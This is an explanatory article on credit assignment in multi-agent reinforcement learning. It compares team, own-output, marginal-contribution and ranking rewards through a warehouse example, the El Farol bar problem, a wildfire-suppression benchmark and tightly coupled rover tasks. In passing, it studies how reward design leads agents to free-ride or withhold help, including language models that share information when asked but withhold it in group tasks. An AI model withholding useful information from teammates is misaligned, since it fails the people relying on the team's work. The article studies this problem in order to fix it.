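# When individual credit stops learning agents from helping each other

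## How rewards teach an agent to help or to stop

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, or each action, contributed to an outcome, so that training reinforces the right behaviour. It arises whenever several agents learn together, such as robots in a warehouse or language models solving a problem in conversation. The designer can give every agent the same score for the whole group's results or give each agent its own score. Separate scores are usually easier to learn from, but some don't reward an agent for improving a teammate's results, so the agent learns to stop doing so. Here, helping means acting in a way that raises teammates' results or the team's total while bringing the helper little or no direct gain.

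Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked which private rewards produce a good result for the whole system when each agent pursues its own. They compared the designer to a government writing anti-trust law. The government has to redirect motives that people already have, but the designer of artificial agents chooses the motives, so if the agents work at cross-purposes, the reward is the natural place to look for the cause.

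### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot's controller or a language model, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy gives the probability of picking each available action in each state. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) defines the usual goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards from now on. Later rewards often count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a discount of 1% per step makes a final reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

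Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The agent acts for a while, then the training program adds up the return and makes actions more likely if they came before a high return and less likely if they came before a low one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as the basis of almost all policy-optimisation algorithms. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest, the size of each adjustment depends on the return minus a baseline, such as the average return, so the agent learns from results that were better or worse than usual. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same rule for training language models.

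For an agent with only two choices, to help or not to help, the rule boils down to one line. Let p be the probability that the agent helps. Averaged over many trials, each update moves the log-odds of helping by

step size × p × (1 − p) × (reward when it helps − reward when it does not).

The baseline cancels out. The agent learns to help more often if the bracket at the end is positive and less often if it is negative. An agent can learn to stop helping even if it has no preference for itself over its teammates, because its reward was lower when it helped.

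### Credit across time and credit across agents

Even a single agent faces a credit problem, because a reward at the end of a long task does not show which earlier actions earned it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem in language models, describes an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then dozens of correct ones. If the task fails and training scores only the final outcome, the correct calls receive the same penalty as the wrong one.

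Assigning credit among agents is a separate problem. Suppose five robots share a reward for the day's deliveries. Even if each robot could identify which of its own fifty moves mattered most, it still couldn't determine whether any of them affected the result.

Helping tends to raise both difficulties at once, because the benefit comes later and goes to another agent. For example, Zhang's survey lists as an open question whether an agent should receive credit for sending a useful message. The methods it covers credit only actions that directly affect the task.

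### Four signals and one blocked aisle

Four kinds of reward recur throughout the research, under a confusing variety of names.

An *own-output reward* scores only what the agent itself produced, not its effect on teammates; papers often call it a local or individual reward. A *team reward*, also called a shared, global or collective reward, is one score for the whole group, which every agent receives unchanged. A *marginal-contribution reward*, usually called a difference reward, is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without this agent or its action. A *ranking reward* depends on doing better than teammates, and includes schemes that reward only the winner. *Individual credit* means any scheme in which each agent has its own score, so it covers all of these except the team reward.

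Suppose two robots, A and B, work in a warehouse, and A can spend its shift either carrying parcels or clearing a blocked aisle. If A carries parcels, each robot delivers one. If A clears the aisle, A delivers none and B delivers three. If A were absent, B would deliver one. The team is better off when A clears the aisle, because it delivers three parcels instead of two. Whether A learns to do so depends on which number it receives as its reward.

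| Signal to A | If A carries | If A clears | What A learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | 1 | 0 | to stop clearing |
| Team reward | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | to clear |
| Marginal contribution | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | to clear |
| Ranking (A's lead over B) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | to stop clearing |

Three of the four rewards give individual credit, but only marginal contribution teaches A to clear the aisle, so having its own score can't be what stops A from helping. Own output stops A because it leaves out B's parcels. Ranking subtracts B's parcels, which makes the push against helping three times as strong as under own output. Marginal contribution counts B's parcels and subtracts the one that B would have delivered anyway. Because that subtraction is the same whatever A does, the difference in reward between clearing and carrying is exactly the same as under team reward.

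Marginal contribution is hard to measure because nobody observes how the warehouse would have done without A. Someone has to rerun the shift without A, simulate it or estimate the outcome, which is called the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for teams of language models by removing one agent, holding the others fixed and subtracting the result from the full team's. Zhang points out that removing agents one at a time takes one comparison per agent, so the work grows with the team.

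Team reward has its own difficulty, because somebody must decide what the team's score counts. In the warehouse it counts parcels, no matter who delivered them. *s³* (2026), a method for training swarms of language models, rewards the team if at least one member reaches the correct final answer, and reduces that reward by up to a quarter depending on how much text the team generated. *s³* rejects the obvious alternative, averaging the scores of the agents' own answers, on the ground that it rewards each agent for being right itself, which encourages the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus. If that is correct, a reward that looks collective can still encourage agents to work alone.

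### Helping that costs the helper and helping that is free

A gives up a parcel to clear the aisle. Some researchers explicitly want agents to make this kind of sacrifice. The goal in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) is the highest total reward for the group, and agents are expected to give up some of their own reward when that raises the total. The paper contrasts this with the "greedy" case, in which each agent maximises its own return.

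When agents can all help each other at some loss to themselves, they can face a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The warehouse becomes a social dilemma if B can clear an aisle for A too. Suppose clearing reduces a robot's own deliveries by one parcel and increases its teammate's by two. Each robot delivers one parcel if both carry and two if both clear, but if A clears and B only carries, A delivers none and B delivers three. If each robot is rewarded only for its own deliveries, carrying earns it one parcel more than clearing whatever the other robot does, so both learn to carry and each delivers one parcel instead of two.

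Other kinds of help don't reduce the helper's own output. Suppose A knows of an open route and can radio it to B without losing any time. A delivers one parcel either way, while B delivers three with the message and one without it. Under team reward, A receives four for sending the message and two for staying silent. Under marginal contribution, it receives three and one. Under own output, it receives one in both cases, so the bracket in the update rule is zero and training neither strengthens nor weakens the habit of sending the message. The habit drifts, and a very small penalty for the length of a message or a second's delay is enough to tip A towards silence.

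Under a ranking reward, sending the message lowers A's score because it takes A from level with B to two parcels behind. A learns not to send it. So when an agent doesn't give help that seems to have no downside for it, we should check whether its score depends on how its teammate does.

### Two standing objections to team reward

There are two long-standing reasons not to reward every agent with the team score, even though, judging by the table, that would be enough to get agents to help each other.

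Team reward allows free-riding, which means collecting a share of the team's reward while contributing little. If A stays in a corner, B still delivers one parcel, and A receives team reward for it. A reward based on marginal contribution gives A nothing, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* prefers it to a shared score partly because it discourages free-riding.

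The objection holds only in some cases, however. Under team reward, a robot receives one if it parks and three if it clears the aisle. If A receives the whole team score and effort carries no penalty, parking is a bad policy, and good training should eliminate it. Free-riding can be the better policy when those conditions don't hold. Suppose the extra effort of clearing rather than carrying is equivalent to losing 0.6 of a parcel for A. With the full team score, A still comes out 0.4 ahead by clearing. If the two robots split the score equally, clearing brings A an extra 0.5 for 0.6 of effort, so A does better to leave the aisle alone. Free-riding can also persist when the teammate is strong enough to succeed alone, because the score is then the same whether A works or not and gives A no incentive to contribute.

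The other objection is noise. *All learning is local* (Chang, Ho and Kaelbling, 2003) compares learning from an individual reward to having a personal coach, and learning from a team reward to sitting in a large class that hears only how the class did as a whole. If the warehouse had a hundred more robots, and each one's daily deliveries varied independently with a standard deviation of about one parcel, the team's daily total would have a standard deviation of about ten. A's choice to clear the aisle would change that total by one. It would take about 800 days of clearing and 800 of carrying before the difference in average totals was two standard errors from zero, and twice as long with two hundred extra robots.

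*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same effect for policy-gradient learning, where teammates' contributions enter each agent's estimate of how good its own action was and slow learning down. Chang and colleagues found that the effect can also undo learning. They trained ten agents in a small grid world on the sum of everyone's rewards. About half found the best route early. When the others caught up, the total rose for reasons unrelated to the early learners, whose performance then dropped sharply as they "unlearned" what they knew. The agents could not affect one another in this experiment, so it did not test whether they would help each other.

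Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that even the best algorithm can face this difficulty. In their construction, each of n agents has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the learner sees only the average reward. That average can take only n + 1 values, so each trial gives very little information about which action is right for each agent. The number of trials needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. For a city of 100,000 traffic lights, with one trial a day, they estimate on the order of 100,000 days, though their exact lower bound is about 2,800 days (more than seven years). If the learner sees each agent's own reward, the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

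This is the best argument for separate scores, but it is easy to overextend. The procedure behind the logarithmic result uses the separate rewards to estimate how the whole system works, then chooses the policy with the best total. It never tells an agent to maximize its own reward. Bagnell and Ng also tested agents that learned from their own rewards, on a ring of computers in which a machine is more likely to fail when its neighbour has failed. These agents improved much faster than agents that learned from the global reward, but Bagnell and Ng note that this method is not guaranteed to reach the best cooperative solution. It probably helped that a machine which keeps itself running also protects its neighbours, so raising its own output mostly helped the team, whereas in the blocked aisle, an agent that raises its own output hurts the team.

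### Never discovered, lost, or withheld

A team in which nobody helps can have arrived there by different routes, and the remedies differ.

An agent may never have discovered helping. The update rule contains the factor p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when an agent helps half the time and about 0.001 when it helps once in a thousand trials. Even under a reward that favours helping, learning is then 250 times slower. It can be slower still, because clearing an aisle brings a reward only if B goes on to use it. If B has not yet learned to, A's rare attempts bring no reward under any of the four signals, and switching from own output to team reward changes nothing until both robots happen to do their part on the same day.

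Alternatively, the agent may have learned to help and then stopped. In this case, the helping rate rises, or starts high, and then falls during training. This happens when a robot that initially clears the aisle half the time is rewarded for its own output. Correcting the reward late may not bring the helping back, because by then p is close to zero and the robot is in nearly the same position as one that never discovered clearing the aisle.

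Finally, an agent may be able to help but not do so. Language models are a prominent example, since they can pass on a fact before anyone trains them as a team. If a model shares information when asked directly but withholds it in a particular group task, lack of skill does not explain the withholding.

A helping rate near zero at the end of training is compatible with all of these. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to measure the helping rate throughout training and separately test whether the agent can help when the situation plainly calls for it.

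## Wildfire crews trained on four kinds of reward

Marginal contribution was the only individual score under which robot A learned to clear the aisle. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center worked out the theory behind this score in the late 1990s. A 2026 experiment with simulated wildfire crews compared marginal contribution with a team reward, an own-output reward and a learned estimate of marginal contribution.

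### What the subtraction does

Let z stand for the actions of all the agents together and G(z) for the team's score. Around 1999, Wolpert and Tumer proposed paying agent i

G(z) − G(z without i).

"Without i" means the designer replaces i's action with a fixed default, such as doing nothing, and leaves everyone else's action unchanged. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film about a man who sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived.

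As in the warehouse, the subtracted term is the same whatever i does, so as long as teammates' actions stay the same, the reward ranks i's actions just as the team's score does. Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that this holds for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The designer can then choose this term purely to make the reward easier to learn from.

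The subtraction also removes the noise from teammates that makes team reward slow to learn from. If n similar agents contribute independently to G, each one accounts for about 1/n of its variance. G(z without i) contains the rest, so the subtraction cancels it. In the warehouse with a hundred extra robots, A would need about eight days each of clearing and carrying instead of 800. The cancellation is complete if G is the sum of the agents' contributions, and partial if they interact.

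The choice of default can matter too. Tumer and Wolpert had up to 1,000 agents each decide whether to include one faulty sensor in a set, to make the sensors' errors cancel out. Subtracting the average result over the agent's own possible actions worked much better than subtracting the result of one fixed default. It was also the only method they tried that improved faster than random selection as the number of sensors grew.

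Wolpert and his co-authors named the two properties a designer wants. A system is *factored* if a change in any one agent's behaviour raises that agent's reward if and only if it raises the team's score. *Learnability* is how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own behaviour, divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. Team reward always gives a factored system, since each agent's reward is the team's score, but its learnability is poor in a large team. Own-output reward tends to have good learnability but doesn't guarantee a factored system. Marginal contribution gives a factored system as long as teammates don't react to the agent, and it is usually far more learnable than the team's score.

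A weaker condition, that the agents' rewards add up to the team's score, is not enough. It ensures that any change that raises every agent's reward also raises the score, but it doesn't rule out changes that raise one agent's reward and lower another's by more. In the warehouse, own-output reward meets this condition because the two robots' parcels add up to the team's total, yet A still learns to leave the aisle blocked.

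### Too many people at the bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which W. B. Arthur introduced in 1994. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x × e^(−x/6) to the group, which peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. The bar can comfortably hold only a quarter of the agents in a week, so the best arrangement puts six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2. Those 132 agents help the group by keeping the other six nights pleasant, even though they have a miserable evening themselves.

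The agents learned from one of three rewards: the team's total for the week, their marginal contribution, or an equal share of each night's value among the people who came. Wolpert and colleagues considered the equal share the natural choice. It works much like an own-output reward because it ignores how one more visitor affects everyone else's evening.

In a typical week after 2,000 weeks of learning, the group's total was 13.05 with marginal contribution, 6.01 with team reward and 3.25 with equal shares. Equal shares did so badly because an agent that leaves the crowd of 132 for a night with six visitors sees its share rise from almost nothing to 0.31, so it learns to switch, even though the value of that night to the group falls by about 0.03. Under marginal contribution, the agent's reward for switching is that −0.03, which is slightly worse than the zero it gets in the crowd, so it learns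 to stay. Under equal shares, agents keep moving to the emptiest night until each has about 24 visitors, which makes every night bad. Over 50 runs, the total under equal shares got worse as the agents learned.

Team reward eventually reached the best arrangement but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as marginal contribution. In an easier version where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as marginal contribution. Wolpert and colleagues put the learnability of marginal contribution at about 11 times that of team reward in this problem.

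### Teammates who react

The ranking argument depends on teammates' actions staying the same. If teammates react to what agent i does, i's action affects the subtracted term through their reactions, and the reward can rank i's actions differently from the team's score. The theorem that Wolpert and colleagues proved therefore requires the designer to reset everything the agent affects, including what its teammates do later, and not just remove the agent.

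Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a version of the bar problem to make the simpler calculation fail. Each leader chose a night, and two followers had to go on the same night. To compute a leader's marginal contribution, the program removed the leader but left the followers where they were, a combination that could never occur. The researchers chose the payoffs to make this error as harmful as possible, and leaders that maximised their marginal contribution drove the group's total to its minimum. When the program removed each leader together with its followers, the agents reached the best possible total. Starting with random groups of three and, after 500 weeks, regrouping the agents whose choices matched most closely also worked.

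Helping often depends on how a teammate reacts. Clearing the aisle is useful because B then drives through it. If the calculation removes A's clearing but keeps B on the new route, B gets stuck and delivers nothing, so A is credited with three parcels instead of two. This error is harmless because A still learns to clear the aisle. The leaders' error was of the same kind, but it reversed the ranking.

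### Eight crews and one learning algorithm

Simulating what would have happened without a given agent is also difficult when chance plays a large part, as it does in a fire. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces FLARE, a simulator that can save a fire at any moment and replay it from there with different actions but the same random events.

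Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells for up to 100 steps. At each step, each agent chooses one of five movements and one of four suppression options. Ground crews can wet a single cell or clear a fireline, a strip of bare soil that has to start from the edge of the map or another line. An aircraft can wet up to nine cells at once, but it carries only eight loads of water, has to stop during random no-fly periods, and can't make a drop if a ground crew is within one cell of the target. Each agent sees the fire around it and a rough summary of the rest of the map, but not where its teammates are.

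Moghaddasi trained crews on four reward signals. The team reward was the burning added in each step, counted as negative. The own-output reward counted the cells an agent treated on or next to the fire, whether or not this saved anything. The exact marginal contribution reward was the burning an agent's treatment prevented, which the simulator measured by replaying the step without that treatment. For the fourth signal, a critic (a learned model that predicts future reward) estimated each agent's contribution without replays.

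All the crews learned by multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The setups for team reward, own output and exact marginal contribution differed only in the reward. Learned credit also required a different critic and replaced part of MAPPO's usual calculation for judging an action. Each signal had eight training runs of about three million agent steps, with different random seeds, and was tested on the same 30 new fires. The burn score is the time each cell spent burning, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. The table gives the average of the middle four of the eight runs.

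| Signal | Burn score, default rules | Burn score, both rules changed |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Own output | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Exact marginal contribution | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Credit from a learned critic | 27.0% | – |

Under the default rules, exact marginal contribution beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of runs that shared a seed. It led team reward by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 7.7) and own output by an average of 3.9 points. The benefit varied a lot between runs. The best run scored 17.4%, while the worst scored 25.3%, only slightly better than the 26.1% for the team-reward run with the same seed.

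The two versions of each step must replay the same random events, because subtracting one result from the other removes noise only if both contain the same noise. In a separate test, Moghaddasi let the fire spread differently in the two versions. The variance of the credit became 934 times larger, and 47% of the credits were negative, even though a treatment can never increase burning in FLARE.

One worry about the result is that crews rewarded for preventing immediate burning might simply have learned to exploit a default rule that lets ground crews wet cells without carrying any water. In a fire that Moghaddasi had chosen in advance as an illustration, crews trained on exact marginal contribution did favour wetting cells at the fire's edge. Their fire went out at step 69 with a burn score of 4.0%. With crews trained on team reward or learned credit, the fire burned to step 100 and the score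 was about 18%.

Moghaddasi therefore retrained the crews under changed rules. When ground crews had to stop and refill after eight uses of water, those trained on exact marginal contribution still outscored those trained on team reward by 5.2 points. When firelines could also start from burned ground, they again outscored the team-reward crews in all eight pairs. Their lead with both changes was 9.9 points, compared with 7.3 in new runs under the default rules, so unlimited water doesn't explain the advantage.

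The crews did not yet fight fires well. In tests under an earlier version of the rules, Moghaddasi compared them with a simple scripted strategy that had information about the whole fire and every agent's position. Crews trained on exact marginal contribution beat the script in three of five scenarios but lost to it when there were several fires at once or more aircraft.

The comparison doesn't count the extra simulation the replays require, because Moghaddasi gave every signal the same number of training steps. *Look Back* (2026), which tests several credit methods on a simpler one-step task, counts every simulated alternative as an interaction with the environment. With K agents, marginal contribution then needs 1 + K interactions per episode. The paper's own method needs 1 + 3K, yet after ten million interactions it did better than marginal contribution with 8 and 20 agents and about as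 well with 60.

### Accurate predictions, inaccurate credit

Most tasks have no simulator that can go back to an earlier moment. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, faced this problem in the video game StarCraft, where they trained each unit in a small army as a separate agent. Their method, COMA, trains a critic to predict the team's return, Q, from the situation and everyone's actions. Agent i's credit is

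Q(i's action, teammates' actions) − the average of Q over all of i's possible actions,

with teammates' actions fixed and each of i's actions weighted by how likely i is to take it. The critic can do this for any situation without running the game again, and the designer doesn't have to choose a default action.

In the first tests, COMA's average win rates in four battle scenarios were 87%, 81%, 82% and 47%, four to ten points above the best alternative that Foerster and colleagues trained with the same restricted view of the battlefield. Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) trained rovers to spread out over landmarks and predators to stay close to moving prey. COMA did well with three rovers but struggled as the team grew, while exact marginal contribution kept working. With five or eight predators, COMA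 did worse than agents learning independently from the team reward. Castellini and colleagues traced this to errors in the critic, which has to estimate the value of actions that agents rarely take, so it has little data on them.

FLARE made it possible to check the credit that critics give to individual actions. Moghaddasi took four trained critics, saved eight moments from fires fought by the crews trained with each, and replayed each agent's 20 possible actions from those moments to the end of the fire, 16 times per action. The critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² (the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for) between 0.91 and 0.95, but the credit they gave to actions was 9 to 16 times too large. With 64 replays per action, at moments earlier in the fire, it was 20 to 42 times too large. Random noise makes the measured credit look bigger than it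 is, and more replays reduce that noise, which raises the ratio. Even these figures are therefore probably underestimates.

A critic can predict returns this accurately and still be this wrong about credit because one agent's action barely changes the return. For one of the four critics, the typical error in a predicted return was 0.0117, while the typical size of the credit measured by replay was 0.00014, about 80 times smaller. Much of the prediction error is the same for all of an agent's actions and cancels when the program subtracts the average, but an error of about 0.0013 remained, nine times the size of the credit. More accurate predictions of returns would not necessarily fix this, because at each moment the critic learns only the result of the action the agent took and has to estimate what the other 19 would have done.

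Exaggeration alone wouldn't do much harm, because the learning algorithm rescales credit before using it. If every credit were 20 times too large, the crews would learn the same thing. So the damage must come from how the critics compared one action with another. Replays couldn't confirm this directly, because even 256 per action were too noisy to rank an agent's actions correctly. One indirect sign of trouble is that the critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training. They also gave credit in many cases where none of the 20 actions had changed the outcome in any replay.

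Another reason learned credit scored poorly in the main comparison is that four of its eight crews stopped learning because their action scores had all passed a limit built into the program. Removing the limit didn't help. The new crews scored 27.3%, against 26.6% for team reward. When Moghaddasi also trained the critic on replays of actions that agents hadn't taken, the score was 26.9%. Both versions did worse than team reward in all eight pairs. This form of individual credit used the right formula but did no better than a shared score, because the estimates in the formula were poor.

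### Why own output beat team reward

In the warehouse and the bar, rewarding agents for their own results was the worst choice or close to it. In FLARE, rewarding them for their own output beat team reward in all eight pairs under the default rules, by an average of 1.7 points, and also did better when both rules changed. The FLARE results are evidence against automatically giving every team a shared score.

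The likely reason is that an agent that treats more cells near the fire usually helps the team as well. The own-output reward measured each agent's own work, without the noise from seven teammates and a randomly spreading fire, and the work it encouraged was mostly useful. But it also rewarded wasted work, including treatments that prevented no burning, and it rewarded both agents when two treated the same cell. A reward based on exact marginal contribution gives neither agent credit when both treat a cell in the same way, because removing either one changes nothing. Such a reward also causes trouble in tasks that need several agents at once, because a lone agent's contribution is zero.

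FLARE is a weak test of helping, though. It gives crews only a few ways to help a teammate without directly reducing the fire, such as staying out of an aircraft's way or starting a fireline that another crew can extend. The burn scores don't show how often crews did either. Own-output reward gives an agent no reason to help in these ways, so the fact that it beat team reward may only mean that such help mattered less in this task than a clear signal did.

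### Blocked drops and late benefits

Here too, exact marginal contribution misses a way that one agent can interfere with another. Suppose a hand crew moves next to an aircraft's target and the rules cancel the drop. The simulator calculates the crew's credit by comparing the step with a version that removes only what the crew did to the fire. The crew's move remains in that version, so the drop is cancelled in both. The crew therefore loses no credit for the cancelled drop and can even earn credit for wetting a cell that the aircraft would have covered. Team reward does reflect the lost drop, but combines it with everything else that happened in that step.

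This probably made little difference to the results. In 256 sampled cases, Moghaddasi replaced an agent's whole action with staying still and applied the rules again. The agent's credit was the same every time, and no teammate's treatment changed. Those cases came from crews trained under the earlier rules, which exempted some aircraft treatments from the check for nearby ground crews. Blocking may therefore be more common under the current rules. A crew also can't see where the aircraft are, which would make blocking hard to unlearn even if the crew were penalized for it.

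The reward also misses benefits that come later. A fireline dug well ahead of the fire prevents no burning in the step when the crew digs it, so it earns nothing then. When the fire arrives several steps later, the line is there in both versions of the replay, so its benefit cancels out. MAPPO adds an agent's later rewards to the credit for its earlier actions, so a crew can still learn to walk towards a fire it will treat later. But if a crew's line makes a teammate's later work more effective, the reward for that work goes to the teammate.

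The same problem affects marginal contribution in general when the program adds it up over many steps. Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, correctly concluded that subtracting at the current step is safe, but subtracting at later steps as well can pull agents away from the team's goal, because the amount subtracted later depends on a situation that the agent's earlier action helped to create. Castellini and colleagues offered a proof that the subtraction leaves the average policy update unchanged, so that agents still learn to pursue the team's score, but this does not hold when the subtraction includes later steps.

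Suppose A clears the aisle on Monday, which lets B deliver three parcels on Tuesday, whatever A does that day. Tuesday's total includes those three parcels with or without A, so none of them count toward A's marginal contribution that day. If clearing also meant A delivered one fewer parcel on Monday, A learns to stop clearing. Here, rewarding marginal contribution discourages helping, just as rewarding own output does.

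Li and colleagues proposed subtracting less and less at later steps. In three tasks where agents had to move into position together, full subtraction at every step sped up early learning but usually gave a worse final result than team reward. Reducing the subtraction slightly kept most of that speed and gave a better final result. On StarCraft, full subtraction was unstable and performed poorly, and the best setting for the hardest battles was much closer to team reward. Errors in a learned reward model probably explain part of these results, since the agents had no exact replays to learn from.

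FLARE can replay a moment for more than one step, so it could reward a crew for a fireline that stops the fire later. Moghaddasi suggests training crews this way but has not yet done so.

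## Rovers whose task needs several agents at once

Marginal contribution suited the wildfire crews partly because a single crew could prevent some burning by itself. Other tasks are tightly coupled, which means the team gets a reward only if several agents do their part at the same time. An agent that does its part before its partners arrive has a marginal contribution of zero, even if the team can't succeed without it.

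### The first rover and the fourth

The usual test of this problem is a simulated team of rovers exploring a flat area with scattered points of interest. *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models* (Dixit, Airiau and Tumer, 2020) describes a typical version, in which each rover senses roughly how many points of interest and how many other rovers lie in each of four directions. A small neural network turns those eight readings into a movement. A point counts only if enough rovers are within range of it at once. Its score is then its value divided by the average distance to the closest rovers, counting only as many rovers as the point requires.

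Suppose a site is worth 10 points and needs three rovers, ignoring distance for now. If only one or two rovers are there, each one's marginal contribution is 0, because the site scores nothing with or without it. When a third arrives, the team would lose all 10 points if any one of them left, so each earns 10. If a fourth joins, removing any one still leaves three, so all four earn 0.

The first rover to arrive helps, because the site then needs only two more, but it learns nothing from waiting there. The fourth rover to arrive earns nothing, and its arrival cuts the other three rovers' rewards from 10 to 0.

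Team reward has the same problem. A lone rover receives 0 from the site whether it waits or leaves. A spare rover receives 10 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no incentive to stay.

Giving a spare rover no reward is often right, because it could be observing another site, but it would be wrong if rovers sometimes broke down. If each rover works nine times out of ten, three rovers observe the site 73% of the time and four observe it 95% of the time, so the fourth raises the expected score from 7.3 to 9.5. Marginal contribution reflects this on average, because each of the four is sometimes one of exactly three working rovers and then receives 10, an average of about 2.2 per trial. But the rovers can learn this only if breakdowns happen during training.

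The redundancy problem is also less severe when rovers are at different distances from the site. If three rovers are one unit away and a fourth is two units away, removing a near rover lowers the score from 10 to 7.5, so each near rover gets 2.5 and the far one gets 0.

The waiting problem gets worse quickly as a site needs more rovers. Suppose a site needs three rovers, the team has only three, and each visits with probability p. A visit is rewarded only if both of the others come too, so the bracket in the update rule is 10 × p². At p = 0.05 that is 0.025, and all three meet about once in 8,000 trials. If the site needed six rovers and the team had six, they would all meet about once in 64 million trials.

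Rovers can even learn to avoid the big site. Suppose each of the three could instead visit its own small site, which is worth 1 and needs only one rover. The bracket becomes 10 × p² − 1, which is negative unless p is above about 0.32. With six rovers and a big site that needs all six, p has to be above 0.63. Rovers that start below the threshold visit the big site less and less, although three of them would score 10 there and only 3 at the small sites. The calculation is the same for team reward and marginal contribution.

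### Imagined partners

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, proposed a way to reward the rover that arrives first. Instead of removing the agent, as marginal contribution does, D++ adds copies of it and measures the gain:

(G with n copies of the agent added − G) / n.

The program adds imagined copies of the rover at its current position, one at a time, until the team's score rises. It then divides the gain by the number of copies. For the lone rover, one copy changes nothing, but two complete the group of three and raise the score by 10, so the rover earns 10/2 = 5. The program also calculates the rover's ordinary marginal contribution and uses whichever number is higher. Without that step, three rovers that had succeeded would earn nothing, because more copies would not raise the score.

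| Rovers at the site | Team's score | Marginal contribution of each | Reward of each with D++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10/2 = 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10/1 = 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the number of copies gives rovers a reason to gather. Suppose three rovers are waiting, each at its own site worth 10. Each earns 5 because it needs two copies, but a rover that joins another earns 10 because the pair needs only one. Without the division, a rover would earn 10 at any of the sites and would have no reason to move.

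D++ also solves the problem of the small sites. A rover at the big site now earns at least 5 whatever its teammates do, compared with 1 at its own site, so the bracket is positive for every p. But the incentive shrinks as a site needs more rovers. At a site worth 10 that needs six rovers, the first arrival earns 10/5 = 2. If the small sites were worth 3 each, rovers that rarely visited the big site would again learn to avoid it.

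The imagined partners may also never arrive. If the site needs six rovers and the team has only five, all five can gather there and earn 10 each while the team scores nothing. Marginal contribution prevents this, because a rover that doesn't affect the score earns 0. D++ offers less of this protection because it also rewards steps that could raise the score if more rovers joined.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 robots and 10 points of interest, each needing three observers in one experiment and six in another. They also tested nine robots of three types with 15 points of interest, each needing either one robot of each type, or three of one type and one of each of the others. The program kept a population of neural-network controllers for each robot, randomly changed them, formed teams by drawing one controller from each population, and kept the controllers that scored best.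 D++ beat both team reward and marginal contribution, which performed worse when the coupling was tighter or the robots differed. In the tests with mixed types, the researchers plotted progress against the number of times the program calculated the team's score, so the comparison included the extra calculations that D++ needs.

Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer later found, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, that rovers trained with standard D++ failed to coordinate when sites needed particular types of rover. If a site needs a driller, a camera and a radar, imagining more drillers will not complete the group. In their version, each rover learns which types of imagined partner tend to produce a reward and picks those more often. This beat picking types at random by over 40%, and it still worked well with 15 types, when random picking had become much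 worse.

### Scores that nobody has seen yet

D++ needs a scoring function that can calculate what the team would have scored with extra rovers present. A simulator has one, but in many real tasks the agents see only the team's actual score.

In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues had each agent estimate the team's score function from experience and use that estimate to calculate its own marginal contribution. With tight coupling, the original problem returns because three rovers almost never meet at a site by chance, so the agents have almost no examples from which to learn the value of success.

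Dixit, Airiau and Tumer used uncertainty to make up for the lack of examples. Their rovers estimate the team's score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also measures how uncertain each estimate is. When the program estimates the score with imaginary partners beside a rover, it adds a bonus for uncertainty. An untried arrangement therefore looks promising until the rovers try it and find out its score.

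They compared this method with a neural-network estimate and with D++ using the true scoring function. When sites needed two rovers, all three did about equally well. When sites needed three, in a world with 10 rovers and 18 sites, the network did poorly and the Gaussian process came close to D++ with the true function. The Gaussian process performed only slightly worse when sites needed nine rovers.

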